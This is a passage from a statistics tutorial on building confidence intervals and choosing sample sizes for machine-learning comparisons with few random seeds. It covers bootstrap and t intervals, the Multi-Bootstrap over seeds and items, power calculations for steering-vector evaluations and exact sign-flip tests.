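Five seeds are more typical. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, tested AI agents that try to improve a training script, with and without a memory of their earlier attempts. The best score without memory averaged 0.899 over five seeds, and 10,000 bootstrap resamples gave an interval of 0.892 to 0.907. A t interval based on the reported standard deviation of 0.009 would be about 0.888 to 0.910, which is about 50% wider. The wider interval doesn't affect the main result, because the agents with memory scored about 0.94. The choice of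 interval matters more when comparing agents with two different kinds of memory, whose scores averaged 0.939 and 0.941. Their bootstrap intervals meet only at 0.940, which might suggest a real difference, but t intervals would overlap over more than half their length. Wong sensibly doesn't treat the difference as meaningful.

Averaging over many tasks removes only one of the two causes. Suppose a researcher steers towards 50 different concepts, runs three seeds for each, and bootstraps the seeds separately within each concept. The 150 runs make the standard error estimate stable enough to use the normal multiplier. But the bootstrap standard error is still 18% too small, because each concept has only three runs. If results vary about equally across seeds for each concept, the coverage is about 89%. Hesterberg encountered a more extreme case while teaching at the UK's Department for Work and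 Pensions, where a survey had only two people in each group. Its bootstrap standard errors would have been 29% too small, however many groups there were.

### More resamples do not help

Increasing the number of resamples from 1,000 to 100,000 does not make up for having only three seeds. It gives a more precise estimate of the percentages in the table of 27 resamples, but those percentages are already known exactly and give an interval of 4 to 9. Finding out what a fourth run would have scored requires running more seeds.

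In Wang and colleagues' results for five observations, coverage rose from 81.0% with 50 resamples to 83.1% with 100, but only to 83.8% with 5,000. Using too few resamples can still change the interval. With 100 resamples of 4, 5 and 9, in 28% of attempts the all-4 resample comes up fewer than three times, which moves the lower end of the interval from 4 to 4.33. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use so that two people who analyse the same data get nearly the same interval.

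*A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (Lam, 2022) builds intervals from as few as one resample by using a t multiplier based on the number of resamples. In a test with 100 observations, a single resample gave intervals with 92% coverage, although they were very wide. The method's guarantee holds only as the number of observations grows, so it is useful when there is plenty of data and refitting a model takes a lot of compute. It corrects for having few resamples but not for having few observations, so it does not make a comparison with three seeds reliable.

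### Other intervals for the same three differences

Statisticians have proposed many repairs. Applied to the differences between A and B, the main ones disagree a lot:

| Interval | How it sets its ends | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | Middle 95% of the resampled means | 4 to 9 |
| Reverse percentile, or "basic" | Percentile interval reflected about the mean | 3 to 8 |
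| BCa | Resampled means, with cut-offs adjusted for bias and skewness | 4 to 7.7 |
| Expanded percentile | Resampled means, with more extreme cut-offs | 4 to 9 |
| t with bootstrap standard error | 4.30 bootstrap standard errors on each side | 0.6 to 11.4 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | t interval shifted towards the longer tail | 1.2 to 14.4 |
| t | 4.30 ordinary standard errors on each side | −0.6 to 12.6 |
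| Bootstrap t | Multipliers estimated by resampling | Minus infinity to infinity |

The **expanded percentile interval** is Hesterberg's correction for the two causes of narrowness. It keeps more of the resampled means, with cut-offs chosen so that the interval would match the t interval if the means followed a bell curve. For five observations, it discards 0.1% at each end instead of 2.5%. For three, the cut-off at each end is less than one in ten million, but the lowest and highest means each make up 3.7% of the resamples, so the interval is again the range of the data. The expanded interval is also the range of the data with four seeds. Hesterberg found that it did much better than the ordinary percentile interval on normal data, but was still poor with five observations.

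**BCa** ("bias-corrected and accelerated") moves the two cut-offs separately to allow for bias and skewness, but it corrects neither cause of narrowness. For the values 4, 5 and 9, it is narrower than the percentile interval, and its endpoints depend on how the software treats ties. The usual formula counts the share of resampled means below the observed mean of 6, and six of the 27 are exactly 6. Counting none of these six as below gives an interval of 4 to 7.7, and counting half of them gives 4.3 to 9.

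The **t interval with bootstrap standard error** is useful for statistics that have no simple formula for the standard error, such as a ratio of two scores. For a mean it has no advantage, and here it excludes zero only because its standard error is 18% too small. Multiplying the bootstrap standard error by $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$ fixes this and, for a mean, gives the ordinary t interval.

The **bootstrap t** corrects the multiplier instead of the cut-offs. For each resample, one calculates how many standard errors its mean lies from the original mean, using the resample's own standard error. The endpoints of the middle 95% of these values replace the multipliers from the t table. The method doesn't assume normality, and it adapts to skewed data. But a resample such as 4, 4, 4 has a standard error of zero, and dividing by it gives an infinite value. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence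 intervals for the mean*, gives the probability of such a resample as $n^{1-n}$ when all observations differ. This is 1/9 for three observations, 1/64 for four and 1/625 for five. With three, more than 2.5% of the values are infinite in each direction, so the interval is the whole number line. This reflects how little one can learn from three observations without further assumptions, but it is no use for comparing methods.

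Owen proposes a version of the bootstrap t that avoids the problem by giving every observation a random weight, often close to zero but never exactly zero, instead of drawing whole observations. Its intervals are always finite. In Owen's tests with 2 to 20 observations, they were generally shorter than ordinary bootstrap t intervals and had better coverage than BCa intervals.

The **skewness-adjusted t interval** requires an estimate of skewness, and three values are too few for a useful one. With the simple estimate that Hesterberg suggests, the skewness of three values cannot exceed 0.385, however skewed the population is. The adjustment moves the interval for A and B up by 1.8 points because of a single result, the 9.

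The intervals above all pair A and B by seed. Resampling the two methods' scores separately gives a percentile interval of 2 to 10, which still excludes zero. An unpaired t interval that assumes equal standard deviations is −1.0 to 13.0, only slightly wider than the paired one. The difference is small because pairing lowers the standard error from 2.5 to 1.5 points but also reduces six scores to three differences, which raises the t multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30.

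For three to five seeds, the t interval seems the best default. Guérand and Nguyen's interval for their five seeds, quoted earlier, is a t interval. With five seeds, a simple alternative that doesn't assume normality is the range from the lowest to the highest difference, which contains the true mean 93.75% of the time if the differences are continuous and symmetric.

### What simulations found

These conclusions don't depend on one example. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty*, simulated 10,000 datasets for each combination of distribution, sample size and statistic, including samples of four and eight, which few earlier studies had covered. They counted how often each method failed a fairly lenient standard, which for a 95% interval means a coverage between about 92.4% and 97.3%:

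| Method | Failures with 4 observations | Failures with 8 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 100% | 78% |
| BCa | 100% | 89% |
| Double bootstrap | 81% | 50% |
| Bootstrap t | 50% | 72% |

Overall, they recommend the double bootstrap, which resamples each resample to find better cut-offs. The table covers medians, standard deviations and extreme percentiles as well as means, and some of these are much harder to estimate than a mean. For the mean alone, they compared the double bootstrap with the t interval in 36 settings at each sample size. With four observations, the t interval was clearly better in eight settings and the double bootstrap in four. With eight observations, each was clearly better in four settings, and with 32, the double bootstrap was clearly better in 14 and the t interval in three. So there is a good case for using a more elaborate bootstrap with a few dozen seeds,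 but not with four.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* points the same way.

This large 2026 study compared intervals for the mean of each of nine image segmentation measures. With 10 observations, the t interval had significantly better coverage than the percentile, basic and BCa intervals on all nine measures. With 25 or 50 observations, its coverage was significantly better than BCa's only in some cases, and with larger samples the advantage disappeared.

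For a plain mean over a handful of seeds, bootstrap intervals are not more robust than t intervals, although advice in machine learning often favors the bootstrap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives the formula for the t interval across seeds and then says that bootstrap intervals are often more robust, especially for scores combined over several tasks. Hesterberg remarks that people tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones, which is backward.

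The textbook's source for this advice, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), is more careful. It proposed bootstrapping runs separately within each task, and tested the idea on an algorithm that had been run 200 times. The researchers repeatedly drew a few of the 200 runs, calculated an interval from them, and checked whether it contained the score based on all 200. Percentile intervals did well with 10 runs per task but were too narrow with three. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that one way of combining scores gave reliable bootstrap intervals with more than 10 seeds, but concluded that researchers generally need at least 100 for each pairing of algorithm and environment. The two papers combine scores differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but neither supports a bootstrap over three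 seeds.

Bootstrapping test items has a similar weakness when there are few items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the intervals' coverage was erratic, and often below 95%, with fewer than 50 items and an accuracy of 80% or more.

### When a run occasionally fails

The t interval has exactly 95% coverage only if the differences follow a normal distribution, and results across seeds may not. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, an early guide for reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warned that both the t-test and the bootstrap can have misleading error rates when their assumptions fail. A method that usually works but occasionally fails badly is a particularly difficult case.

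Suppose method A beats method B by about 6 points on nine seeds out of ten, but loses by 54 on the tenth because its steering vector ruins the model's text. The two methods are then equal on average. A sample of three seeds has a 73% chance (0.9³) of including no such failure. The differences might then be 5, 6 and 7, which give a 95% t interval of 3.5 to 8.5. If the ordinary seeds vary by about a point, the 95% t interval contains the true average difference of zero only about 27% of the time. The percentile bootstrap interval does equally badly.

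No formula applied to 5, 6 and 7 can fix this, because the failures don't appear in these numbers. Owen cites a more general theorem by Bahadur and Savage. Without any restriction on the distribution, a method that guaranteed 95% coverage of the true mean would have to include every other possible value just as often, which would make it useless. This is because a very rare and very extreme result can move the mean anywhere while hardly ever appearing in a sample. Scores between 0 and 100% can't be arbitrarily extreme, so a guarantee is possible for them. But with three seeds, the standard guaranteed interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is the mean plus or minus 78 points.

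This can happen with real training runs. Three of the eight pretraining runs in *Through the Looking Glass* turned out badly. Three of the eight chosen at random would have had an 18% chance of all being good. Any t interval based on three good runs would have ended below a perplexity of 20.5, while the average of all eight runs is about 22.7.

When failures are rare, the interval should extend further towards them. Hesterberg explains that a sample with too few values from the long tail has both a mean that is too far from the tail and a standard deviation that is too small. For an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, the t interval needs about 5,000 observations before it misses between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side, while the bootstrap t interval needs about 100.

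Less demanding standards require fewer seeds. Owen quotes a rule by Boos and Hughes-Oliver that a t interval has total coverage of at least 94% when $n \geq (5.66\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the skewness. For the exponential distribution, this gives 129 observations. For a method that fails on one seed in ten, the skewness is about 2.7 and the rule requires more than 200 seeds. Few interpretability researchers could run that many, except for methods that take as little compute as fitting a probe.

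Skew sometimes affects paired comparisons less. If both methods' scores have the same distribution, the differences between them are symmetric, even though each method's scores are skewed. Skew remains a problem when one method fails more often than the other, which may well be the most important difference between them.

It therefore helps to report failures separately from the average. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* does this by estimating the probability that a new training seed reaches the second phase of the task in most test episodes. When all 50 seeds did, the Wilson interval for this probability was 92.9% to 100%, so up to 7% of new seeds might still fail. When three seeds out of three succeed, the same formula gives 44% to 100%.

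If a run fails, the researcher has to decide whether to count it. In one of Wong's experiments, agents with a memory tried to reduce a small language model's prediction error. Three seeds reduced it by 0.0616, 0.0607 and 0.0642 bits per byte, while all 30 attempts on the fourth failed and produced no score. Wong reported leaving that seed out of the average gain. A t interval from the other three runs is 0.058 to 0.067, but counting the failed seed as a gain of zero widens it to −0.003 to 0.096. Leaving the seed out is reasonable if a fault in the computing cluster caused the failure, but not if the agent caused it, and Wong could not determine which.

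## Combining seeds with evaluation items and deciding how many items to use

The t interval for methods A and B, −0.6 to 12.6 points, accounts for variation across seeds on the same 100 prompts. A researcher who wants to claim that A is better on prompts of this kind in general also has to account for the choice of prompts.

### The variance of a mean difference

Suppose a researcher runs both methods with $S$ seeds and scores every run on the same $N$ items. Let $d_{si}$ be A's score minus B's on item $i$ with seed $s$. It has four parts:

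$$d_{si} = \delta + a_s + b_i + e_{si}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true average difference, $a_s$ is how much seed $s$ favours A across all items, and $b_i$ is how much item $i$ favours A across all seeds. The residual $e_{si}$ is whatever remains, such as a lucky reply or a prompt that happens to suit one particular steering vector. If the parts vary independently, the mean of all $SN$ differences has the variance

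$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{res}}}{SN}$$

All $N$ differences from one seed contain the same $a_s$, so averaging over more items doesn't reduce seed noise. Similarly, all $S$ differences on one item contain the same $b_i$, so adding seeds doesn't reduce the noise from using a fixed item set.

The item variance measures only how much A's advantage changes from item to item, so difficulty that both methods share adds nothing to it.

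The differences of 4, 5 and 9 points have a variance of 7 squared points, which estimates the seed variance plus a hundredth of the residual variance. If A and B also get different results on 20% of prompts, a seed variance of 3, an item variance of 1,560 and a residual variance of 400 would fit both figures. The item and residual variances are large because a single prompt scores either 0 or 100. The table gives the standard error of the mean difference for several designs, first with a seed variance of 3 and then with one of 36.

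| Seeds | Prompts | Standard error, seed SD 1.7 points | Standard error, seed SD 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Using ten times as many seeds barely helps with 100 prompts and the smaller seed variance, and going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 barely helps with three seeds and the larger seed variance.

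If the claim is only about the 100 prompts in the experiment, the item term drops out. The standard error for A and B is then 1.5 points, as before.

To estimate the full standard error from real data, one can average the differences over items for each seed and calculate the standard error of these $S$ averages, then average over seeds for each item and calculate the standard error of those $N$ averages. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is slightly too large because both parts include the residual term, but this is fairly harmless. For A and B, the two standard errors would be 1.5 and 4.1 points, and the combined one 4.4.

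The multiplier depends on which part is larger. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives approximate degrees of freedom for looking it up in a t table:

$$\nu \approx \frac{(SE_{\text{seed}}^2 + SE_{\text{item}}^2)^2}{SE_{\text{seed}}^4/(S-1) + SE_{\text{item}}^4/(N-1)}$$

For A and B, $\nu$ is about 66, so the multiplier is 2.0 and the interval runs from −2.8 to 14.8 points. If nearly all the variance came from the three seeds, $\nu$ would be close to 2 and the multiplier close to 4.30.

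### Which source dominates

Under greedy decoding, items often contribute more uncertainty than seeds. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, ran one model with three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks tested. It compares models using intervals over items instead.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) estimated all the variance components for a comparison of agents with and without a memory. The study trained each kind with 30 seeds on small grid worlds and tested every agent on the same 64 maps, which serve as the items. For the memory-free agents, the variance in success rate between maps was 0.0911, so with 64 maps the item term alone contributes ±7.4 points to the interval for success on new maps. Narrowing that interval to ±5 points would require at least 140 maps, however many seeds were used.

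The difference between the two kinds of agent is easier to estimate, because the effect of maps that are hard for both cancels out. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that an interval of ±5 points requires 21 seeds if the claim covers only the 64 test maps, and 178 if it covers new maps. By the same formula, doubling the number of maps would reduce the 178 seeds to about 30.

The researcher also replayed each trained agent three more times to see how much of the variation between seeds came from chance in the evaluation. Chance accounted for 25% of the variation in the difference in success rates and 76% of the variation in a yes/no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task. Replaying the saved checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Repeated evaluation therefore helps much more with the verdict than with the success rate. A steering paper that counts the seeds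 on which a method "works" may have the same problem if many runs score close to the threshold.

Seeds can also matter far more than items. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) compared two versions of Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that a model's prediction depends on. They used 2,996 images and five separately trained models that predicted where a person was looking. For each version, they deleted the pixels it ranked highest and measured how far the predicted direction moved.

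With 10% of the pixels deleted, the new version moved the prediction an average of 1.97° further than the old one. The seed-level t interval, computed over the five models, was ±0.58°, about six times as wide as the ±0.10° interval from a bootstrap over images. Both intervals excluded zero, so either one would support the conclusion that the new version was better in this comparison.

The choice between the bootstrap and the seed-level test did matter with 70% of the pixels deleted. After three training runs, the bootstrap interval excluded zero, while the seed-level test was far from significant. After two more runs, neither method showed a significant difference. The average difference over all five runs was 0.06°, with a bootstrap interval of −0.01° to 0.14° and a seed-level p-value of 0.87. Adding images instead of runs would only have given a more precise average for the same three models.

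The two analyses agree at 70% because the average there is close to zero. With 80% of the pixels deleted, the seed-level p-value is 0.32, although the five-run bootstrap interval of −0.53° to −0.42° seems to clearly favor the old version. The two analyses conflict in the same way at 60% and 90%. Bin Zaqy and Bent rightly rely on the seed-level test. Even that test provides little evidence about other people's faces, since all 2,996 images show the same person.

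### The Multi-Bootstrap

*The MultiBERTs* introduced a bootstrap that resamples seeds and items together. It starts with a grid of scores for each method, with one row per item and one column per seed. In the paired form, each seed gives one run of A and one run of B that belong together, such as the same pretrained model with and without an intervention. The steps are:

1. Draw $S$ seeds at random from the $S$ available ones, with replacement.
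2. Draw $N$ items from the $N$ available ones, also with replacement.
3. In A's grid, take the scores where the drawn rows and columns cross. If the draw includes a seed twice and an item three times, their shared score counts six times. Average these scores.
4. Do the same in B's grid, with the same seeds and the same items.
5. Subtract B's average from A's.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 many times, usually at least 1,000. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

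The unpaired form is for methods whose runs don't correspond, for example because each method pretrains its own models. It changes only step 4, which draws a new set of seeds for B but keeps the same items. This treats the two methods' seed effects as unrelated. If they are positively correlated, the interval will be too wide, which is safer than being too narrow.

When a researcher has only one published score for the older method, *The MultiBERTs* recommends computing an interval for the new method alone and reporting where the old score falls relative to it, because one score can't show how much the old method varies. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure averages over them and resamples only the pretrained models.

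The researchers applied both forms to gender bias in BERT, an early language model. They measured the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and employment statistics. Across 25 pretraining runs of ordinary BERT, the correlation averaged 0.423 but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then trained each of the 25 models further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average fell to 0.261, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave p = 0.001 for the reduction.

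They also pretrained 25 new models on the altered text from the start, to see whether this reduced the bias more than the extra training did. It seemed to, by 0.06 to 0.07, but the p-value depended heavily on what they resampled:

| Resampled | Difference in correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

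Resampling only the seeds makes the result look convincing, but it then applies only to these 60 occupations. Resampling only the occupations gives a borderline result that applies only to these 50 trained models. When we resample both, the data are compatible with no difference. These p-values are one-sided, so each is the share of resamples in which the difference went the other way. Two-sided p-values would be about twice as large.

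*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) described resampling rows and columns separately for large tables of data, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extended the method to tables with more than two dimensions. The 2011 paper cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap can be exactly right for data of this kind. Separate resampling is mildly conservative, meaning it somewhat overestimates the variance. With many seeds and many items, it counts the residual variance about three times, because residual noise makes both the seed averages and the item averages differ and also enters directly.

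With few seeds, this may not be enough to make up for the narrowness of bootstrap intervals. The theorem that justifies the Multi-Bootstrap assumes that the numbers of seeds and items both grow without limit, so its guarantee needs many of both. If items contribute most of the variance, as in the example of A and B, the interval will still be about right with three seeds. But it is hard to tell from three seeds whether items do contribute most of the variance. The 25 runs per method in the BERT study were a much better basis.

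### How many items a comparison needs

At a success rate of 60%, a score based on 100 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100}$, or 4.9 points. This is nearly as large as the 6-point difference between A and B, so 100 prompts are unlikely to be enough.

Planning the number of prompts requires choosing the smallest difference worth detecting and the **power**, the probability that the test detects a true difference of that size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A test at the 5% level detects a difference if the observed value is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below this threshold about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Detecting a 6-point difference with 80% power therefore requires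 a standard error of about 2.1 points.

If both methods answer the same prompts, the difference on a prompt is +1 when only A succeeds, −1 when only B succeeds, and 0 when they agree. With disagreement on a share $q$ of the prompts and a true difference $\delta$, its variance is $q - \delta^2$. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of shared prompts, which in terms of $q$ becomes

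$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(q - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

For $\delta = 0.06$ and $q = 0.20$, this is 428, or about 430 shared prompts. With separate prompts for each method, the variances of both scores add up. At success rates of 66% and 60%, the requirement is then about 1,000 prompts per method. Other cases work the same way:

| True difference | Shared prompts, 10% disagreement | Shared prompts, 20% disagreement | Shared prompts, 30% disagreement | Separate prompts, per method |
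|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 | 4,130 |
| 6 points | 210 | 430 | 650 | 1,010 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 230 | 350 |

The last column assumes that the weaker method succeeds 60% of the time. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many prompts. With 100 shared prompts and two methods that disagree on 20% of them, the power to detect a 6-point difference is only 27%, and the true difference has to be about 12 points for the power to reach 80%.

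The disagreement rate is rarely known in advance, but a small pilot can give a rough estimate. Two steering vectors for the same behaviour in the same model will probably agree on most prompts, so testing both on the same prompts is especially useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they increase power without requiring extra resources.

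Kotawala measured how much pairing helps in practice, using 40 comparisons between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a public leaderboard. The paired formula required fewer questions in every comparison, with a median reduction by a factor of 2.15. The formula also seems to work on real data. For three of the pairs, Kotawala drew the required number of questions at random 1,000 times, and the test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws.

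In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power. These included all seven differences of 2 points or less. Even a benchmark of 10,042 questions was too small to detect a lead of 0.46 points with that power, and one standard test gave p = 0.049 for this lead while another gave p = 0.054.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar formula. It suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example with invented but plausible values, and few steering studies use that many.

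Several popular sample-size calculators are designed for separate samples. A user might try to adjust the result for pairing by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two methods' scores. Kotawala shows that this gives about half the correct number for three of the five calculators and formulas tested. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

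The required number of items also rises if they come in related groups. For a comparison of two models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects, the formula for independent questions gives 432. But one model's lead was concentrated in certain subjects, and adjusting for this raises the number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The adjustment is uncertain because there are only 14 subjects, but it suggests that 430 prompts written from a handful of templates may be too few to test a steering vector.

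Some items turn out to be unusable, so it makes sense to plan for extras. In the protocol in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own behaviour, the researchers set the number of items before they looked at the test data. Their power calculation showed that they needed 154 usable items. Because one in eight had been unusable during development, they raised the number to 176, then rounded it up to 200.

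All these figures leave out seed noise, so they apply only to a comparison of two particular steering vectors. A comparison of two methods for building vectors also has to include the seed term. Detecting 6 points with 80% power requires the estimated difference to have a variance of at most 4.6 squared points. With the smaller seed variance in the earlier example, three seeds contribute 1.0, and about 470 prompts are enough to keep the total within 4.6. With the larger seed variance, three seeds contribute 12, so no number of prompts is enough. Ten seeds would contribute 3.6, and about 1,600 prompts would then be enough. These numbers are a little optimistic because they use the multipliers for large samples.

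### Rates near 0 or 100%

Steering methods often succeed on nearly every prompt or hardly any. Suppose that a steered model refuses all of 20 harmful requests. The textbook interval for a proportion, known as the Wald interval, is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of items. For 20 out of 20, the square root is zero, and the interval is 100% to 100%. The percentile bootstrap gives the same answer, because every resample consists of 20 refusals. Yet a model that refuses only 90% of such requests would still refuse 20 in a row 12% of the time.

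The Wilson interval, which appeared earlier for the share of seeds that succeed, avoids this. With $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This pulls the center of the interval towards 50%, roughly as if one had observed two more successes and two more failures. With many items, the pull is negligible. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* compares it with several alternatives:

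| Interval | How it works | 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | Rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | Middle 95% of resampled rates | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | Formula above | 84% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | Wald interval after adding two successes and two failures | 81% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | Every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject | 83% to 100% |
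| Pseudo-count bootstrap | Percentile bootstrap after adding one success and one failure | 86% to 100% |

In the paper's simulations, the Wald interval's coverage sometimes fell to 60% or lower when the rate was high and there were fewer than 50 items. The last four intervals in the table did well. Clopper–Pearson coverage never fell below 95%, but its intervals are slightly wider. The pseudo-count bootstrap, which the paper introduces, is most useful for measures that aren't simple proportions, such as the F1 score.

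The choice of interval matters even when some items fail. For a rate of 88% on 30 items, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%. With 300 items, their endpoints differ by at most half a percentage point.

The paper also calculates that an Agresti–Coull interval of at most ±5 points requires 320 items at a true rate of 70%, 245 at 80%, and 145 at 90%. An interval half as wide requires 562 items at 90%.

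If several items come from the same source, $n$ in these formulas should be the effective sample size, adjusted for the number of sources. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* makes this second adjustment by multiplying the effective sample size by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ is the t multiplier for the number of sources. In a simulation with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, the second adjustment raised the coverage of the Agresti–Coull interval from 93.0% to 94.7%.

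None of these intervals is meant for the difference between two methods on the same prompts. That comparison depends on the prompts where the methods disagree, and there are few of these when both success rates are close to 100%. If both methods succeed on 95 of 100 prompts, they can disagree on at most ten. With so few disagreements, an exact test on them, like the one for nine wins out of ten in the first section, is safer than a formula based on the normal distribution.

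### Dividing a budget between runs and items

So far, every run has used the same items. If prompts are plentiful, each run can use fresh ones instead, with A and B still sharing prompts within a run. For $S$ runs with $m$ new items each, the variance of the mean difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{Sm}$$

where $\sigma^2_w$ is the item variance plus the residual variance. More runs now reduce both terms, because each run brings new items.

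Suppose that setting up one run takes an amount of computing time $c_r$ and scoring one item takes $c_i$. The total is $C = S(c_r + c_i m)$, so $S = C/(c_r + c_i m)$. Substituting this for $S$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{m}\right)(c_r + c_i m)$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $m$. One is $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}\,c_i m$, which grows with $m$, and the other is $\sigma^2_w\,c_r/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of items per run is

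$$m^* = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_i}}$$

The total budget doesn't appear in this formula. A researcher with more computing time should do more runs of the same size.

In the earlier example, $\sigma_w$ is about 44 points. If the seed standard deviation is 6 points and building the two steering vectors takes as long as scoring 100 prompts, the best number is about 74 prompts per run. With enough time for 1,200 prompts in total, including the setup, the options look like this:

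| Runs | Fresh prompts per run | Standard error (points) | Half-width of the 95% t interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 7 | 71 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 11 | 9 | 4.8 | 10.7 |

Seven runs give the lowest standard error, and their advantage over three runs is even larger for the width of the t interval, because the multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.45. If all seven runs used the same 71 prompts, the standard error would be 5.3 points instead of 3.0.

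If the seed standard deviation were only 1.7 points, the best number of prompts per run would be about 256, and three runs of 300 prompts would have a slightly lower standard error than seven runs of 71. But a t interval based on the run averages would still be narrower with seven runs.

Using fresh prompts in each run also simplifies the analysis. Each run's average difference is then an independent observation that includes both seed noise and item noise, so an ordinary t interval over the $S$ averages accounts for both. But seven runs need about 500 different prompts. If good prompts are hard to write, using all of them in every run is better.

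When a run takes no setup, the formula gives one item per run. A similar result supports the earlier advice to generate one reply to each of many prompts instead of several replies to a few. Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison of algorithms*, cite a proof by Birattari that the best use of a fixed number of runs is a single run on each of as many test problems as possible. They object that this reveals little about how an algorithm behaves on any particular problem. Their method repeats the runs on each problem until the estimated difference between the two algorithms is precise enough, and chooses the number of problems separately to reach the desired power. It divides the runs on each problem between the algorithms in proportion to their standard deviations.

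In steering experiments, repeated replies are mainly useful to someone who wants to know why a steering vector fails on certain prompts.

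## How many seeds are needed, and what three or five can show

If two methods are equally good, one will still beat the other on every seed 25% of the time with three seeds and about 6% of the time with five. Winning on every seed is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when there are so few. To show a difference convincingly, a researcher needs more seeds or an assumption about how the scores vary.

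### The smallest p-value that a few seeds allow

An exact test finds a p-value by rearranging the data and counting, without assuming a normal distribution. The usual exact test for paired differences is the sign-flip test. If methods A and B are equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test goes through every combination of signs and counts how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. Differences of 4, 5 and 9 points have eight sign combinations. Only the original and the one with all three signs reversed give a mean that far from zero, so p is 2/8, or 0.25. Differences of 40, 50 and 90 points would give the same p-value.

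If each method has its own seeds, a permutation test reassigns the scores to the two methods instead. There are 20 ways to split six scores into two groups of three. When every run of A beats every run of B, only the observed split and its mirror image are this extreme, so p is 2/20, or 0.10. With $n$ seeds per method, the smallest possible two-sided p-values are

$$\frac{2}{2^n}\ \text{ for paired seeds and }\ \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}\ \text{ for separate seeds.}$$

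| Seeds per method | Smallest p, paired seeds | Smallest p, separate seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

An exact test needs at least six paired seeds, or four separate seeds per method, to reach the 5% level. With six paired seeds, method A must beat method B on every seed. If A wins on 90% of seeds in general, it will win all six only 53% of the time.

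According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies language models trained with random rewards, the sign-flip test also requires the two scores in a pair to be exchangeable, or their differences to be symmetric around zero. Equal averages are not enough. In the earlier example, a method gains 6 points on nine seeds out of ten and loses 54 on the tenth. Its true average advantage is zero, but six seeds will all favour it 53% of the time, and the test will then give p = 0.031.

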